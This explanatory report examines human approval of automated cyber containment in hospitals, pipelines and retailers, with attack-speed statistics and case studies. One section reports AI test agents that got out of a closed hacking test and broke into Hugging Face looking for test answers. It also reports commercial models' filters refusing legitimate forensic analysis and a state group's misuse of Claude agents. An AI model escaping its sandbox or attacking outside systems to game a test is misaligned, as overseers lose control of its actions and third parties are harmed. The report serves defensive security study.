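# Human approval of automated cyber containment in critical sectors

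## What a containment decision is and where a person can stand in it

In computer security, containment means any action that stops an attack from spreading or doing more damage, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or cutting a network link. Antivirus programs have quarantined suspicious files without human approval for decades. Newer products can isolate whole machines or disable accounts within seconds of an alert. Some vendors now sell AI agents for the same work, meaning programs that choose their own steps and use other software to carry them out.

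In a hospital, bank or power grid, containment can also interrupt a service people depend on. If the software mistakes ordinary activity for an attack, it contains a system that nobody was attacking, which is called a false isolation. But a real attack continues while the software waits for a person to decide. Legislators, regulators, standards bodies and managers have written rules about who may make the decision, and those rules differ by sector, system and action.

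### One alert at two in the morning

Suppose a file server in a hospital starts encrypting its own files at 2:00 a.m. The likely cause is ransomware, malicious software that makes files unreadable so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In the first step, detection, a monitoring program on the server finds that one process has rewritten several hundred files in a minute, and it raises an alert. A scheduled backup can produce a similar pattern, so the alert is evidence of an attack but not proof.

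Triage means finding out whether the alert is genuine and how much it matters. An analyst or software checks which account started the process, whether the hospital had planned maintenance for that night, whether other machines show the same signs, and what the server is for, since a server that holds drug charts calls for different treatment from one that holds old invoices.

The next step is to decide which action to take and on whose authority. Where a machine proposes isolation and a person must agree, the approval delay is the time between the proposal and the person's answer. At this hour, it may include waking a manager, explaining the alert and finding out which wards use the server. An attacker can use this time to reach other machines, and can reach them sooner if the attack is automated. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC),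 is about automated attacks.

Execution usually takes seconds. The monitoring program receives a command and then blocks every connection except the one to the security team. This keeps the ransomware from reaching shared drives and other machines. It does not restore encrypted files or, by itself, stop the ransomware from encrypting the server's own disk. To stop that encryption, someone must also kill the process.

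Rollback ends the containment. Staff confirm that the server is clean or that the alert was false, then reconnect it, restore damaged files from backup and check the programs that depend on it. This may take minutes after a false alarm, but it can take days after a real infection, because a server reconnected too early may let the attacker back in.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on this process. NIST (2025) replaced its 2012 guide with a version that ties incident response to an organisation's general management of cyber risk. The older *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* is still helpful on the decision itself. As restated in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, its criteria for choosing a containment strategy are:

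- the potential damage or theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the need to keep services available
- the time and resources that the strategy takes
- how completely it works
- how long it will stay in place

For the hospital server, the first and third of these pull in opposite directions.

A real case close to this example is the May 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). The consultancy PwC reconstructed the attack in *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). On 31 March, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. The HSE had set the software to monitor mode, in which it reports threats without blocking them, and nobody had identified an incident by 6 May. On 12 May Beaumont Hospital found malicious activity and alerted the HSE, according to *Financial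 impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by the Comptroller and Auditor General, Ireland's state auditor. On 13 May the antivirus vendor emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The team asked colleagues to reboot the servers, according to BornCity's summary, *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*. A reboot is weak containment, and the attackers had already set up their access to the first infected workstation so that it would survive one.

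The ransomware ran in the early hours of 14 May. People at the HSE then decided to switch off all HSE computer systems and disconnect the national health network from the internet. PwC found that this removed the attackers' access, but that health staff immediately lost the use of all the systems, including patient records.

Most of the lost time was in triage. Six weeks passed between the first detection and the shutdown, and for most of that period nobody had a containment action to approve. Quicker approval on the night could have saved hours at best. Software set to block might have acted on 31 March, but this is uncertain, because one hospital's antivirus program detected one of the attacker's tools on two systems and failed to quarantine it. The Department of Health fared better. NCSC Ireland (2021) reported that antivirus software and tools deployed during the investigation together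 stopped an attempt to run ransomware there, so software and people both deserve some credit.

### Containment actions from mild to severe

Containment actions vary widely, and the HSE's shutdown was near the most drastic end. The table below lists six common actions, with order-of-magnitude estimates of how long each takes to undo.

| Action | What stops working | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address | Connections with that address, including any legitimate service that shares it | Seconds to minutes |
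| Throttle traffic | Nothing outright; large transfers such as backups slow down | Seconds to minutes |
| Isolate one machine | Everything the machine exchanges with others; programs on it keep running | Minutes if the machine is clean, hours or days if staff must rebuild it |
| Revoke an account | One person's access to every system, or every program that runs under that account | Minutes for a person, often hours for an account that programs share |
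| Cut a network segment | All traffic between a group of machines, such as a laboratory's, and the rest of the organisation | Minutes to reopen the link, hours or days to clear the backlog |
| Stop a physical process | The pump, turbine or production line itself | Hours to days, and some damage is permanent |

The order is only approximate. Revoking the account that runs a hospital's laboratory software can do more harm than isolating ten laptops. Restoring a service can also take longer than reversing the command that interrupted it. An engineer can reopen a network link in a minute, but laboratory staff must still enter by hand the results they recorded on paper during the outage. An action is reversible here if staff can undo it within a time the organisation can tolerate, so the same isolation may be reversible for a receptionist's computer but irreversible for the server that holds the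 drug charts.

RTÉ reported that HSE staff lost email and networked phone lines and fell back on mobile phones, fax machines and meetings in person. The Stack reported that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Full recovery took four months, according to a briefing by the US health department, HHS. These figures do not separate the harm caused by the shutdown from the harm caused by the ransomware.

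### Office IT and operational technology

Office IT handles information such as email, records and payroll. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Isolating an office machine usually cuts off access to information, and people can often work on paper for a while. Isolating a controller in a plant may leave the physical process running while its operators can no longer see or steer it. Engineers call anything a plant needs for safety, control or availability an essential function, and they are wary of security measures that could interrupt one.

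Stopping a process can itself be dangerous. Halting a conveyor belt is usually harmless, but halting a cooling pump may cause an accident. NIST's security control *IR-4 Incident Handling* allows for this by listing responses that range from orderly degradation of a system to shutdown and a return to manual operation. NIST also asks organisations to consider whether the capability to disable a system automatically conflicts with their need for continuity.

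A hospital's file server is office IT, but its ventilation and medical gases depend on OT. Security software may send the same isolation command to either, with very different results.

### Who watches and who acts

In a large organisation the alert reaches a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems for attacks and responds to them. How freely a SOC can act depends largely on arrangements made long before the alert. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that an organisation must first agree legal aspects and policies, then export data from its live systems to a platform where the team can detect and triage malicious activity. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post for the NCSC, he cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems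 are political problems". Unlike an attacker, a defender needs permission from whoever runs the system as well as a technique that works.

Many organisations cannot staff a SOC through the night, so they hire a managed detection and response (MDR) provider, an outside company that monitors a customer's systems and may contain attacks on its behalf. The security vendor Darktrace, for example, advertises round-the-clock SOC support to thousands of customers alongside Cunningham's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* (2026). An MDR analyst may recognise ransomware faster than anyone at a hospital but not know that the surgical team needs the affected server at seven. The contract determines whether the analyst may isolate the server or must telephone the hospital first.

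The Comptroller and Auditor General noted that some Irish hospitals belong to voluntary organisations that are legally separate from the HSE. Whoever first sees an attack may therefore have no authority over the system that needs containing.

### In, on and out of the loop

The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and formal guidance will replace it. The agency distinguishes three positions for a person, which Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, sets out. Applied to containment, they are as follows:

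- Human in the loop: the machine proposes an action, and a person must approve it before the machine carries it out.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action.
- Human out of the loop: the machine acts by itself, and the organisation has placed nobody to intervene at the time.

The NCSC's division covers all kinds of agents, but it suits containment because it depends on when a person can still change the outcome. Other writers use the terms differently. Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey, quoted in Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue*, reserves "human in command" for cases where an agent needs sign-off before any binding action. His "human in the loop" can redirect an agent while it works, which is closer to the NCSC's human on the loop. LASR's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a piece on AI in defence, uses the phrase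 "human in the loop" for the principle that people remain ultimately accountable for what a system does. Accountability is separate from approval, since a hospital's chief executive can answer for an automatic isolation that happened while she was asleep.

An organisation can lose its human on the loop without noticing. A person is on the loop only if they are awake, see the action, and have the means and time to reverse it. If a hospital's software isolates machines at night and its only analyst reads the log at eight, nobody is on the loop until eight, even if the hospital says otherwise. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx made a similar point about AI agents in general, telling Professional Security that an organisation has to know "who pulls the plug at 2am".

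One organisation can use all three positions in the same incident. When ransomware begins encrypting the file server, the hospital's software might block the internet address used to control it, with nobody assigned to review the block at the time. The software might isolate the server while a SOC analyst who can reconnect it watches. It might then propose cutting off the intensive care network and wait for the manager on call to agree. The block and the isolation would be pre-authorised actions, meaning that an accountable person had approved them in advance for stated systems and conditions.

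Deciding which action belongs in which position requires estimating risk. The NCSC has outlined a framework for this, and ITPro reports that the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person without changing the system. Chismon concedes that researchers still need ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. Until those methods exist, a hospital that lets software isolate its servers is relying on its own judgement of what those servers do.

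### Who can require a person

A requirement for human approval can come from four sources, and they differ in who enforces them.

Legislatures make binding law, as do regulators with the power to make rules. Regulators and courts enforce it with orders and penalties. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight, and national authorities enforce them. A containment tool may or may not count as high-risk under the Act.

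Official guidance comes from public bodies that advise, and no one can fine a hospital merely for ignoring it. This guidance includes the NCSC's August advice and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. In a passage that ASIS International quotes, the agencies tell organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

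Guidance can still put pressure on organisations without being legally binding. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guide, is separate from the standards that the US Secretary of Commerce makes binding on federal agencies, and organisations outside government may use it voluntarily. Yet regulators, auditors and insurers commonly refer to the guide when they judge an organisation's preparations, according to IR-OS's *NIST SP 800-61*. That page gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this indirect pressure is.

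Bodies such as the European standards organisation ETSI publish technical standards. One is ETSI EN 304 223, on the security of AI systems. The NCSC referred readers to it in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. Customers then enforce it through their contracts, certification bodies by withholding a certificate, and regulators where the law has adopted it.

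An organisation's management sets internal policy and enforces it through discipline and, more reliably, through software settings that block an action until a second person approves it. Internal policy is usually the only one of the four that names the person to call at night. According to The Stack, the HSE had no single owner for cyber security and no documented runbooks (step-by-step instructions for responding to an incident).

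The source of a requirement also determines who can lift it. A hospital's managers can drop an approval step from their own policy if it proves too slow, but they cannot drop one that the law imposes.

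## How fast attacks move compared with human approval

An approval step is too slow when an attack does its damage between the alert and the approver's answer. Security companies, most of which sell faster containment, publish figures every year on how fast attackers move. Organisations rarely publish how fast their approvers answer, so the comparison has regular data only on attackers.

### Attack times in the 2026 incident reports

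The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time between gaining access to one system and moving to another. Isolating one machine can end the attack before breakout, but afterwards defenders have to find every machine the attacker has reached.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Both figures cover what it calls eCrime, or attacks for money, and exclude espionage by states. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that attackers were 65% faster than a year earlier, which implies a previous average of about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

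The typical intrusion may well break out faster than the 29-minute average, because some breakouts take days and a few slow cases pull the average up. The average also excludes attacks stopped on the first machine, since they have no breakout time.

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures a later event, when attackers start copying data out. It covers more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries, in which the fastest attackers reached this point 72 minutes after first access. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) defines "fastest" as the quickest quarter of intrusions, in cases from October 2024 to September 2025, and gives the previous year's figure as 285 minutes. Data theft is a hard deadline for containment because reconnecting or rebuilding a machine does not undo the theft.

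The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Median dwell time, the time an attacker spends in a network before anyone detects the intrusion, rose from 11 days to 14. But where one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds.

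The 22-second figure shows how soon a minor alert can become a serious one, but it is not a breakout time. The hand-off is so fast because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The second group can then use them at any time, perhaps days later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

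All three companies sell products or services for detecting and containing attacks, and Palo Alto Networks uses its findings to recommend containment "at machine speed". It also credits AI with the drop to 72 minutes. Its investigators saw attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing and scripting, but this does not show how many minutes AI saved. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, is more cautious. He writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the company does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, since most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. Mandiant could also profit from alarm about AI, which makes its caution somewhat more credible.

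### What automated attackers have done

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic described an espionage campaign that had used its own model, Claude. It labelled the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by a technology officer at the software company GitLab, AI agents performed 80–90% of the operations. People stepped in fewer than seven times, at critical decision points, so the attackers also had a human approval step. Anthropic said it noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping it, closing accounts as it found them. These figures show how much of the work the agents did, but they don't include a breakout time to compare with CrowdStrike's.

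The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can attack simulated networks by themselves. One of its tests has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could finish such an attack before a security team stopped it.

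The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has a much fuller timeline. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had not intended the escape or the break-in.

OpenAI's staff had an early chance to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal software service had failed, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline the same day and closed the weaknesses they had found. They resumed testing on 7 July, and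 agents reached the public internet the next day.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the victim's own reconstruction. The first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. In just under 108 hours the agents took about 17,600 actions. The early ones were preparation, and OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. Once inside, the agents moved fast. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that they went from running code in one place to controlling several clusters, or groups of jointly managed servers, in under 13 hours.

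Much of that happened over a weekend. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals, but the company's systems did not raise their severity as they should have, and the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted triage eventually connected them. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which points to Monday, the day of the cut-off. If that is right, at most about 14 of the 108 hours fell between detection and containment, and waiting for approval can account for only part of those.

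Attribution took another week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, or on 16 July by Willison's account of an OpenAI talk, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents again. Early on 20 July, its responders began shutting down what the agents had built, and later that day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials. They reported these to Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The two companies then worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

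OpenAI's containment came on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert. A person had looked at the alert on 27 June and advised against stopping, so slow approval does not explain the gap. A rule that halted any test run caught scanning the network might have prevented the break-in, but it would also have halted many legitimate runs, because scanning is an ordinary part of a hacking test.

By autumn, criminals were attacking ordinary organisations with automated tools that had begun as free software for testing one's own defences. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the NCSC had recorded several incidents involving these tools since September 2026, leading to intrusions and disrupted operations. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes.

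The NCSC published its advice on these attacks on 24 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the eight points, none of which is about faster approval. Most are meant to reduce what the tools can find. The NCSC advises organisations to know what they expose to the internet, close or restrict what they can, fix weaknesses and configuration errors, and keep logs good enough to recognise an automated attack.

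Some of the other points do affect the timing. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may make in a given period, and challenges that block automated visitors both slow an attacker without needing human approval during the attack. The NCSC also recommends honeytokens, which are decoys such as fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch. They raise an early alert that needs less triage, and the attacking agent wastes time on them. The agency expects AI-based defence to become the best answer eventually but says it will take time to mature.

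The emphasis on prevention fits what the NCSC has seen. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the agency's annual review covered 337 incidents, and the AI use it observed in real attacks had made familiar attacks faster and more numerous but had not enabled a new class of attack.

### What approval delay consists of

Approval delay has four parts. Acknowledgement is the time until someone opens the proposal. Investigation is the time that person spends triaging the alert. Escalation is the time it takes to find someone with the authority to act, and sign-off is the time they take to decide. Analysts who are authorized to isolate machines themselves skip escalation.

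Few organisations publish times for the separate parts of a response, but some totals are available from the Hugging Face case. After an alert on 5 July, OpenAI's staff took the damaged service offline within a day. On 19 July, their response took until the early hours of the next day. Both times include the technical work as well as the decisions.

Investigation can also stall for reasons unrelated to the approver. When Hugging Face's team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to a model on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The team was reconstructing the whole attack, and a decision about a single machine needs far less analysis.

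Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes a long-standing industry target, the "1-10-60" rule, which gives a team one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. If the stages run one after another, a team that meets the target exactly finishes after 71 minutes, well past CrowdStrike's average breakout time and one minute before the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' attackers start taking data. Remediation involves more than containment, so a team could isolate the first machine much sooner. The target doesn't show how often teams meet it.

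A simple calculation shows when approval makes the difference. Let D be the time from first access to the alert, A the approval delay and B the breakout time, and ignore the few seconds that isolation takes. A machine acting alone contains the attack at time D, and a person contains it at D + A. Approval lets the attacker break out only if B falls between the two:

D < B < D + A

Suppose the alert about the hospital's file server at 2:00 a.m. comes ten minutes after the attacker's first access. An analyst takes five minutes to see it, fifteen to investigate, twenty to find the manager on call, and five more to get a decision. These steps add up to 45 minutes (A), so isolation comes at minute 55, which is 26 minutes too late to stop an attacker who breaks out at minute 29. If the analyst can see the alert and decide alone within 15 minutes, isolation comes at minute 25, four minutes before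 the breakout. If the attacker breaks out after 27 seconds, even automatic isolation at minute ten is too late.

These times are invented for illustration, but they show that much of the delay may come from finding someone with the authority to approve containment. A hospital could remove that delay and still involve a person in the decision.

The table puts the measured attack times and the industry target on one timeline.

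| Elapsed time | Event | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | One criminal group hands its access to another | Median of the cases with a hand-off, 9% of Mandiant's investigations |
| 27 seconds | Attacker moves to a second system | Fastest case, CrowdStrike |
| 1 minute | Team detects the intrusion | Target, 1-10-60 rule |
| 4 minutes | Data theft begins | Single case, CrowdStrike |
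| 11 minutes | Team finishes investigating | Target, 1-10-60 rule, stages added together |
| 29 minutes | Attacker moves to a second system | Average for criminal attacks, CrowdStrike |
| 71 minutes | Team finishes remediation | Target, 1-10-60 rule, stages added together |
| 72 minutes | Data theft begins | Fastest quarter of cases, Palo Alto Networks |
| Under 13 hours | Agents control several clusters at Hugging Face, counted from first running code there | Single case, Willison |
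| 4.5 days | Agents take their last recorded action against Hugging Face, counted from the first | Single case, noze |
| 14 days | Someone detects the intrusion | Median, Mandiant |
| 122 days | Someone detects the intrusion | Median for espionage, Mandiant |

### The precedent of computer worms

Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human direction, posed the same problem two decades ago. Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At that early rate, the outbreak would have grown about 130-fold in the time an approver took to answer an alert, even if the answer came within a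 minute.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon, Voelker and Savage worked out how soon containment has to start. They used a standard model of epidemics, in which the number of infected machines, I, grows at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of vulnerable machines, and β is the initial rate at which one infected machine infects others. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, which infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. The goal was to keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

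The study compared two ways of containing the worm. Blacklisting blocks each infected machine's address once defenders identify the machine, while content filtering blocks the worm's code everywhere once defenders know what it looks like. Even if every network took part, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes and filtering within two hours. Blacklisting allows less time because the delay starts again for every newly infected machine, which keeps infecting others until it is blocked, whereas the delay for filtering occurs only once.

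The number of decisions an organisation asks its staff to make can matter more than how quickly they make each one. If one analyst needs ten minutes to review each proposal to disconnect a machine, and an automated attack triggers thirty at once, the last machine stays connected for five hours. If the analyst can spend those ten minutes approving one rule that covers all thirty, every machine can be disconnected after ten minutes.

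If a worm is fast enough, neither arrangement leaves time for a person to approve containment. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows as e^(βt), so a worm whose growth rate β is a hundred times higher reaches any given size in a hundredth of the time. The two hours available for content filtering would then shrink to 72 seconds. Slammer spread about that fast or faster.

Intrusions that people run grow much more slowly, because someone has to choose each target. The agents at Hugging Face fell in between. On Saturday 11 July they took 7,677 actions, more than five a minute. Parallel copies shared what they had found, so the agents could pursue several routes at once. But the break-in lasted days, so a person would have had ample time to approve containment if the alerts had reached someone.

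### How much of the delay is late detection

Human approval is too slow for Slammer and for a 27-second breakout. It is probably too slow for an average criminal intrusion at night if the analyst has to wake a manager first. The general claim that people are now too slow is much weaker, because in many attacks most of the time passes before there is anything to approve.

Mandiant's median of 14 days covers the time from intrusion to detection. The hospital's 45-minute approval would add about 0.2% to that, so removing it would barely change how long the attacker had inside the network. Detection takes longer in espionage cases, at 122 days, and in cases of North Korean IT workers who gain access through their jobs. One concealed access tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for an average of 393 days. In such cases investigators may choose to wait before containing anything, because cutting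 off one point of access warns an attacker who has others.

Victims learned of the intrusion from an outside party in 34% of Mandiant's investigations and from the attackers in 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers' share was 44%, because a ransom demand also reveals the intrusion. By the time attackers notify the victim, they have usually finished encrypting or stealing data, which leaves little for a person or a machine to contain.

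Palo Alto Networks found that evidence of an attack was often already in the logs, but security teams had to piece it together from several unconnected systems, which slowed detection in the early minutes. Ireland's health service had the same problem over a longer period in 2021. Correlating alerts better would have helped in all of these cases, regardless of who had the authority to act.

However, Mandiant's sample probably overstates how long detection usually takes. Organisations call in outside investigators when something has gone badly wrong, so attacks that a SOC caught in the first hour seldom appear in the data. As an organisation gets better at detecting attacks, D shrinks and approval delay makes up a larger share of the total.

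Attackers may explore a network for two weeks without setting off an alert, then start encrypting in the middle of the night. The first clear alert arrives only then, so the approver's deadline depends on how fast the encryption spreads, not on how long the attackers have been inside. Containment at that point cannot undo the intrusion, but each minute of approval delay can let the encryption reach more machines. Mandiant advises acting earlier, by treating minor malware alerts as signs of a coming hand-off and removing the infection while it is still on one system. That would mean more containment decisions on weaker evidence, and so more false isolations.

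## What wrong or late containment costs

Isolating a system causes an outage. A hospital that cuts off the server holding its drug charts loses access to them even if the alert was false, in which case it gains nothing in return.

The people who decide also have a reason to hesitate, because waiting can be safer for them even when it is worse for the hospital. An engineer who disconnects a healthy server has plainly caused an outage, whereas one who waits while a real attack spreads can blame the attacker. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, says that a team whose AI breaks remote access by changing a firewall may face discipline or a lawsuit, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

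### Security software that disabled healthy systems

Companies have little reason to announce that they wrongly isolated one of their own servers. The public cases are mostly antivirus errors that affected thousands of customers on the same day.

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified an essential Windows file, svchost.exe, as a virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the software quarantined the file, and the computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who had no serious injury, and the Australian supermarket chain Coles closed several shops because their tills had failed. Staff had to repair many computers by hand because those without a network connection could not download the correction.

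In September 2012 software from another antivirus company, Sophos, classed its own updater as malicious. On machines where customers had set the software to delete or move suspicious files, it disabled the updater, which was needed to download the fix. In April 2017 a third company, Webroot, distributed a rule that treated legitimate Windows files as malware. Webroot withdrew the rule after 13 minutes, but by then its software had quarantined files that customers' machines needed.

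In all three cases the software acted on files and did not cut machines off from the network, but it made the same mistake as in any false isolation, which is to treat a healthy system as infected and stop it. An analyst who saw the same alert from every computer in the building might have suspected the update, although a fast worm would look much the same. These cases don't show how often software wrongly isolates a single machine, so an organisation has to get that figure from its own logs.

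The best-known outage caused by security software came from a faulty update, not a false isolation. CrowdStrike sent the update to its monitoring program for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed too because the program runs in the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many affected machines crashed again at every restart until someone deleted the faulty file by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million.

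The CrowdStrike outage shows how expensive it is to lose many machines at once when staff must repair each one in person. A mass false isolation should be easier to reverse, because an isolated machine normally keeps its connection to the security team. Human approval of containment would have made no difference to the outage, because CrowdStrike's program had not flagged any of the machines as under attack or proposed containing them.

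### Colonial Pipeline's precautionary shutdown

People also shut down systems that may not have been under attack. Colonial Pipeline moves petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the US Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. Just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), Colonial's chief executive told Congress that the employee notified the control room supervisor, who ordered a halt to operations. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed.

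Everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to field operators, may stop work without first finding a senior manager if they believe the safety of the company's systems is at risk. The company had trained its staff to use this authority for physical hazards. The authority also removed much of the personal risk that makes engineers hesitate.

The shutdown was meant to keep the malware out of the OT that controls the pipeline. It came too late to protect the office network, where the criminals had already stolen nearly 100 gigabytes of data and encrypted computers. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a transcript of a hearing held a month after the attack, Blount said that for days the company probably did not know whether the attackers could reach the pipeline's controls. By the hearing, investigators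 had not confirmed any evidence that they had reached them. The alert about the office network was true, but shutting down the pipeline may have been a false isolation, which the supervisor could not have known at 5:55.

Restarting took far longer than stopping. Colonial moved some fuel under manual control within hours and kept the pipes under pressure to speed up the restart, but it didn't begin restarting the whole system until the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Staff first had to search the computers for malware and check the pipeline for physical damage, because they couldn't be sure that the attack was only digital.

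The Colonial Pipeline supplied about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. By the fifth day of the shutdown, more than 1,000 filling stations in the Southeast had run out, mainly because of panic-buying (Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan, 2021). *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (University of Kansas, 2021) describes a study by the economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria, who used daily prices from individual cities to separate the effect of the shutdown from the general rise in demand after the pandemic. They found an average increase of 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas. Most of the increase came as the pipeline was reopening, and it persisted afterwards. This figure does not account for the harm to drivers who queued for an hour or found no fuel.

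The shutdown also made it harder to refuse the criminals' ransom demand. Blount decided on the first evening to negotiate and paid about $4.4 million the next day, because he wanted every means of restarting quickly. The tool the criminals supplied in return worked imperfectly. The authorities later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin he had paid.

A year later the US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, proposed a penalty of $986,400. Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* reports the regulator's allegation that Colonial had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national impact. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* objected that an operator may want to assess the situation before running anything manually, and that the regulator might be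 stretching its safety mandate. Although the allegation concerned Colonial's preparations rather than the supervisor's order, an operator who reads it learns that a quick precautionary shutdown can bring a penalty if the restart is slow.

### Marks & Spencer and Co-op

The same hackers claimed the April 2025 attacks on two British retailers, Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S). Co-op recovered sooner, and a popular explanation is that it disconnected its systems early.

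M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, described the attack on the company in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April by impersonating someone with access to the company's systems, and their entry also involved a third party. M&S discovered them late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and its crisis team met at ten that night. The company then shut systems down itself as a defence. Norman said this was right but that restoring them safely was very difficult. M&S suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025).

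On the same day, Co-op's head of technology, Rob Elsey, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that a caller had impersonated an employee on Friday 25 April and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later the attackers began to misuse it. Co-op's software restricted the account within minutes and alerted staff, who spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking further accounts. On Sunday staff restricted remote access to the company's systems.

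On Thursday 1 May, software inside Co-op's network began trying to contact a website that the attackers used, probably to fetch ransomware. The company's defences blocked the addresses, but the network was making some 4,000 web contacts a minute, and Elsey's team could not be sure that every malicious address was on the block list. On Friday 2 May they took their most drastic step and paused all communication in the affected part of the network. They kept the block in place for about a week and rebuilt roughly 40 key machines. Service returned after about 14 days.

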